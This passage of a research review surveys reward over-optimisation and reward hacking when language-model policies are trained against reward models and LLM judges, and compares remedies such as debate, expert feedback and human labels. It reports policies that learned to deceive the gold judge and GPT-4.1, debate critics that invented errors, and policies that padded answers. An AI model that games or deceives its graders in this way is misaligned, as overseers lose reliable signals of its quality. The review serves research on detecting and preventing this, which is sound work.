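where η sets the size of the step and the mean is over the policy's current answers. Suppose the policy writes four answers with true qualities of 8, 7, 5 and 4, and the judge's rewards give the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The mean is (8 + 7 − 5 − 4)/4 = 1.5, so the policy improves. Later it writes two ordinary answers, again worth 8 and 7, and two that exploit an error in the judge, worth 4 and 3. If the judge prefers the second pair, the mean is (4 + 3 − 8 − 7)/4 = −2, and training makes the policy worse. The judge has not changed, and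 its score on the old test set would be the same as before.

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the correlation between the judge's advantages and an expert's fell as training went on. Measuring this correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert grades, so it is expensive to monitor.

### Over-optimisation of scalar reward models

Over-optimisation means training against an imperfect reward beyond the point where true quality starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in scalar reward models at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and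 scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising well past the peak, so it gives no warning.

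Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in direct preference training, which uses no reward model.

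### Policies trained against reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeats this design with language models as judges. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), some of which reasoned before grading, on grades from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the Qwen3 judges for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

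Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually received the highest possible grade from that judge. Their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept earning higher grades from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of meeting users' requests. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge did this consistently in the 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge's prompt already included safeguards against such answers, and further changes aimed at this deception did not stop it from working.

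The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A Llama policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The policies that started from Qwen models did worse on this benchmark.

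Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set was a poor guide to all this:

| Judge | Agreement (100 = perfect) | Policies' later grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.3 | High, through deception |
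| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | High, through deception |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet gpt-oss-120b gave high grades to the policies trained against it. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and the best results came with nearly 1,000.

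The high grades are weak evidence that reasoning judges make better policies, since policies trained against either kind of judge would serve users badly. One explanation for the grades is that the reasoning judges learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so answers that fooled the small judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b. This fits the results for judges trained without distillation, whose policies fooled only the judge they trained against. But GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and none of the judges were distilled from it, so different models must share some weaknesses.

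The policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. An equation in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company's first open-weight model, suggests why a successful trick can appear so late. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers, its log-odds L = ln(π/(1 − π)) change at a rate of about

dL/dt = c × g × π(1 − π)

where c is a constant of the training recipe and g measures how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives. With g constant, growing from 0.1% of answers to 1% takes almost ten times as long as growing from 1% to 10%, and nearly 70 times as long as growing from 10% to half. A short trial run could therefore end before a rare exploit becomes visible.

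### Policies tested against known answers

In mathematics, whether an answer is correct does not depend on another model's opinion. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, using untuned judges that had no access to the correct answers. The 12 policy-judge combinations included judges from four model families. The table gives results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy over 150 training steps. The second column gives the judge's AUC, the probability that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measured on the policy's answers before training.

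| Judge | AUC | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

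Acceptance rose with every judge, while accuracy stayed level or fell. No combination of judge and policy raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. As a control, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could be chance, so its accuracy may have stayed level under the best judge because the training run was short. The weak judges clearly caused the steep falls in accuracy.

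Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the depth of the reward hacking across the 12 combinations. Testing judges before training can therefore help predict how much they will be fooled, at least when the judges differ widely and the test uses the policy's own answers. Neither condition held for the Qwen3 judges above, which had similar scores and were tested on other models' answers. Even in Wang's study, judges with similar AUCs could have very different outcomes. The AUCs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo judges differed by less than 0.06, but the Qwen judge came to accept 47% of wrong answers and the OLMo judge 89%.

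### Damage to skills the judge does not reward

A policy can also get better at what the judge rewards and worse at other things. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a pairwise judge at the Indian company Gnani.AI on about 98,000 pairs of answers in four Indian languages, labelled by another model. The 26-billion-parameter judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter judge. They did not check it against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

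Training a policy against this judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge. It also lowered the policy's F1 score by 24–38 points on questions that ask for a short extract from a text. The policy still found the right words about as often, but put them in a sentence, which the judge's conversational training had encouraged. When the policy translated into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because it copied the original text.

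Distilling from the version of the policy that existed before training against the judge recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks, and kept all of the general-knowledge gain and about three quarters of the coding gain. The damaged policy wrote answers and was trained to match the earlier version's probabilities for each token. The prompts contained no extraction or translation tasks, so the lost habits came back through the earlier version's general way of writing. Some other skills declined slightly. Averaging the weights of the two versions required no further training, but recovered only 41% of the loss on extraction, compared with 84% for distillation.

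### Debate training

Debate training gives the judge help from a second model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy acted as both the solver, which wrote solutions, and the critic, which critiqued them. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. It had no special training as a judge and did not change during the experiment. If a share r of the votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

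With the judge alone, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With debate it peaked at 74.7%, and with true answers as the reward it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. The gain is only two points, and it rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true answers. But with debate the policy also stayed near its peak for the rest of training. That matters where nobody has the true answers, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so do not know when to stop.

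Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique offset much of this effect.

In debate, the critic can also hack the reward by deceiving the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but could cut off explanations of subtle errors. Even with a limit, critics quibbled over the wording of problems, and with the weakened judge they often invented errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is tolerable because developers discard the critiques after training and keep only the solver's answers. The argument holds as long as the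 solver keeps improving, which is hard to verify outside mathematics.

In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues also tried a pairwise judge, which compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that assessed each solution separately. This may be because a pairwise judge has to reward one solution even when both are wrong, and the more persuasive one is likely to win.

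### Beam and regular human labels

Reflection trained Beam's conversational behaviour against a pairwise judge. For each request, the judge compared Beam's answer with a fixed answer from another model on nine qualities, such as correctness, focus and tone, and gave a verdict on a five-level scale. The order of the two answers stayed the same for any one request, so position bias affected every answer in a GRPO group alike and largely cancelled out. Reflection had also tried grading each answer separately, but the grades used only about a quarter of the reward range and so distinguished poorly between answers.

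The first recipe improved the policy early on, but training collapsed when the policy exploited the judge. The second used stronger judges and stronger answers to compare against, but the policy stopped improving early. For the third, Reflection fixed the exploits it had found. For example, Beam had been adding unnecessary follow-up questions, so Reflection used two additional graders to penalise padding and withheld content. It weighted their penalties by how often they agreed with human labels. It also subtracted a length penalty because the judge favoured longer answers. Under the third recipe, Beam's score rose throughout training.

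That score came from a separate judge, so Reflection checked it against human preferences. Every two weeks, annotators compared answers from the latest version of Beam with those of other models on 200–300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair. Reflection used the labels to recalibrate both judges. Annotators cared most about coverage when early versions left things out, and more about focus as Beam improved, so a judge fitted only to the early labels would have given too much weight to coverage.

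The separate judge predicted that the finished Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. This is good evidence that the policy was not simply fooling the judge, since answers that only fooled the judge should have done much worse with people. However, the comparison covers only one opponent, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall average.

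### Stopping to collect expert feedback

Ye and Benton studied how little expert feedback a judge needs to stay useful. In the basic procedure, the policy trains against a judge of about its own strength until an expert's grades for its answers start to fall. Training then stops, the expert writes feedback on the policy's latest answers, and the judge learns from that feedback before training resumes. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so it is important to stop promptly.

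They tested this on short stories that Qwen3-8B wrote and plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. In both cases the "expert" was a stronger Claude model. When the expert graded every answer during training, the scores it gave rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of those gains each method achieved and how much less expert feedback it needed.

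| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned judge, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Judge prompted with criteria based on the feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times less | About 35%, with 30 times less |
| Judge fine-tuned on the feedback, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |
| Judge fine-tuned on the feedback, more data | 100%, with 3 times less | 100% |

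Updating the judge's prompt takes little compute, but it helped little after the first round and did not beat the untuned judge for Haiku 4.5. Fine-tuning worked much better. The fine-tuned judges were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them every few hundred steps instead of waiting for signs of over-optimisation.

The expert's written reasons were essential. A scalar-output judge trained only on the expert's scores matched the expert well after each update but was over-optimised within 200 steps every time. A judge trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both feedback and scores. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but these differences are large.

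Ye and Benton's percentages are not comparable with the 45% for debate, because Ye and Benton measure gains from the starting policy, while Kenton and colleagues measure them from the peak reached with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues' policy started slightly below 66.7%. If it started at 66%, debate achieved about 77% of the possible gain by Ye and Benton's measure, and the judge alone achieved about 58%.

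### Costs and assumptions of the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | More computation for every answer | Training ends before the policy finds the judge's errors |
| KL penalty or early stopping | A smaller possible gain | Developers can tell when quality has peaked |
| Debate | More training steps, and work to balance the two roles | Critiques expose real errors more often than they mislead the judge |
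| Regular human labels | Paid annotators throughout development | People can recognise good answers, and their labels keep up with the policy |
| Written expert feedback | Thousands of detailed critiques | The expert can still assess the policy's answers |
| Distillation from an earlier version | A further training run | The earlier version still has the lost skills, and someone notices the loss |

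Expert feedback is quick to collect only when a model provides it. Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning set-up for stories needed 3,000 critiques to start and 1,500 more for each update. If each critique took a human expert 12 minutes, the average time PRIMEAPE's annotators spent on a pair, the first batch would take 600 hours and each update another 300. Using a model instead assumes that the policy cannot deceive it, but policies did deceive gpt-oss-120b, even though it was far larger than the policies it graded. Human checks like Reflection's are therefore worthwhile even when a model does most of the grading.

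Debate needs no labels during training, which makes it attractive for tasks that people cannot assess quickly, but it requires extra computation and tuning. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the normal learning rate to keep training stable, and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. They suggest that a strong enough judge might allow longer critiques without being misled. A judge retrained on fresh human labels would be a natural one to try, since their own judge was untuned and never updated.
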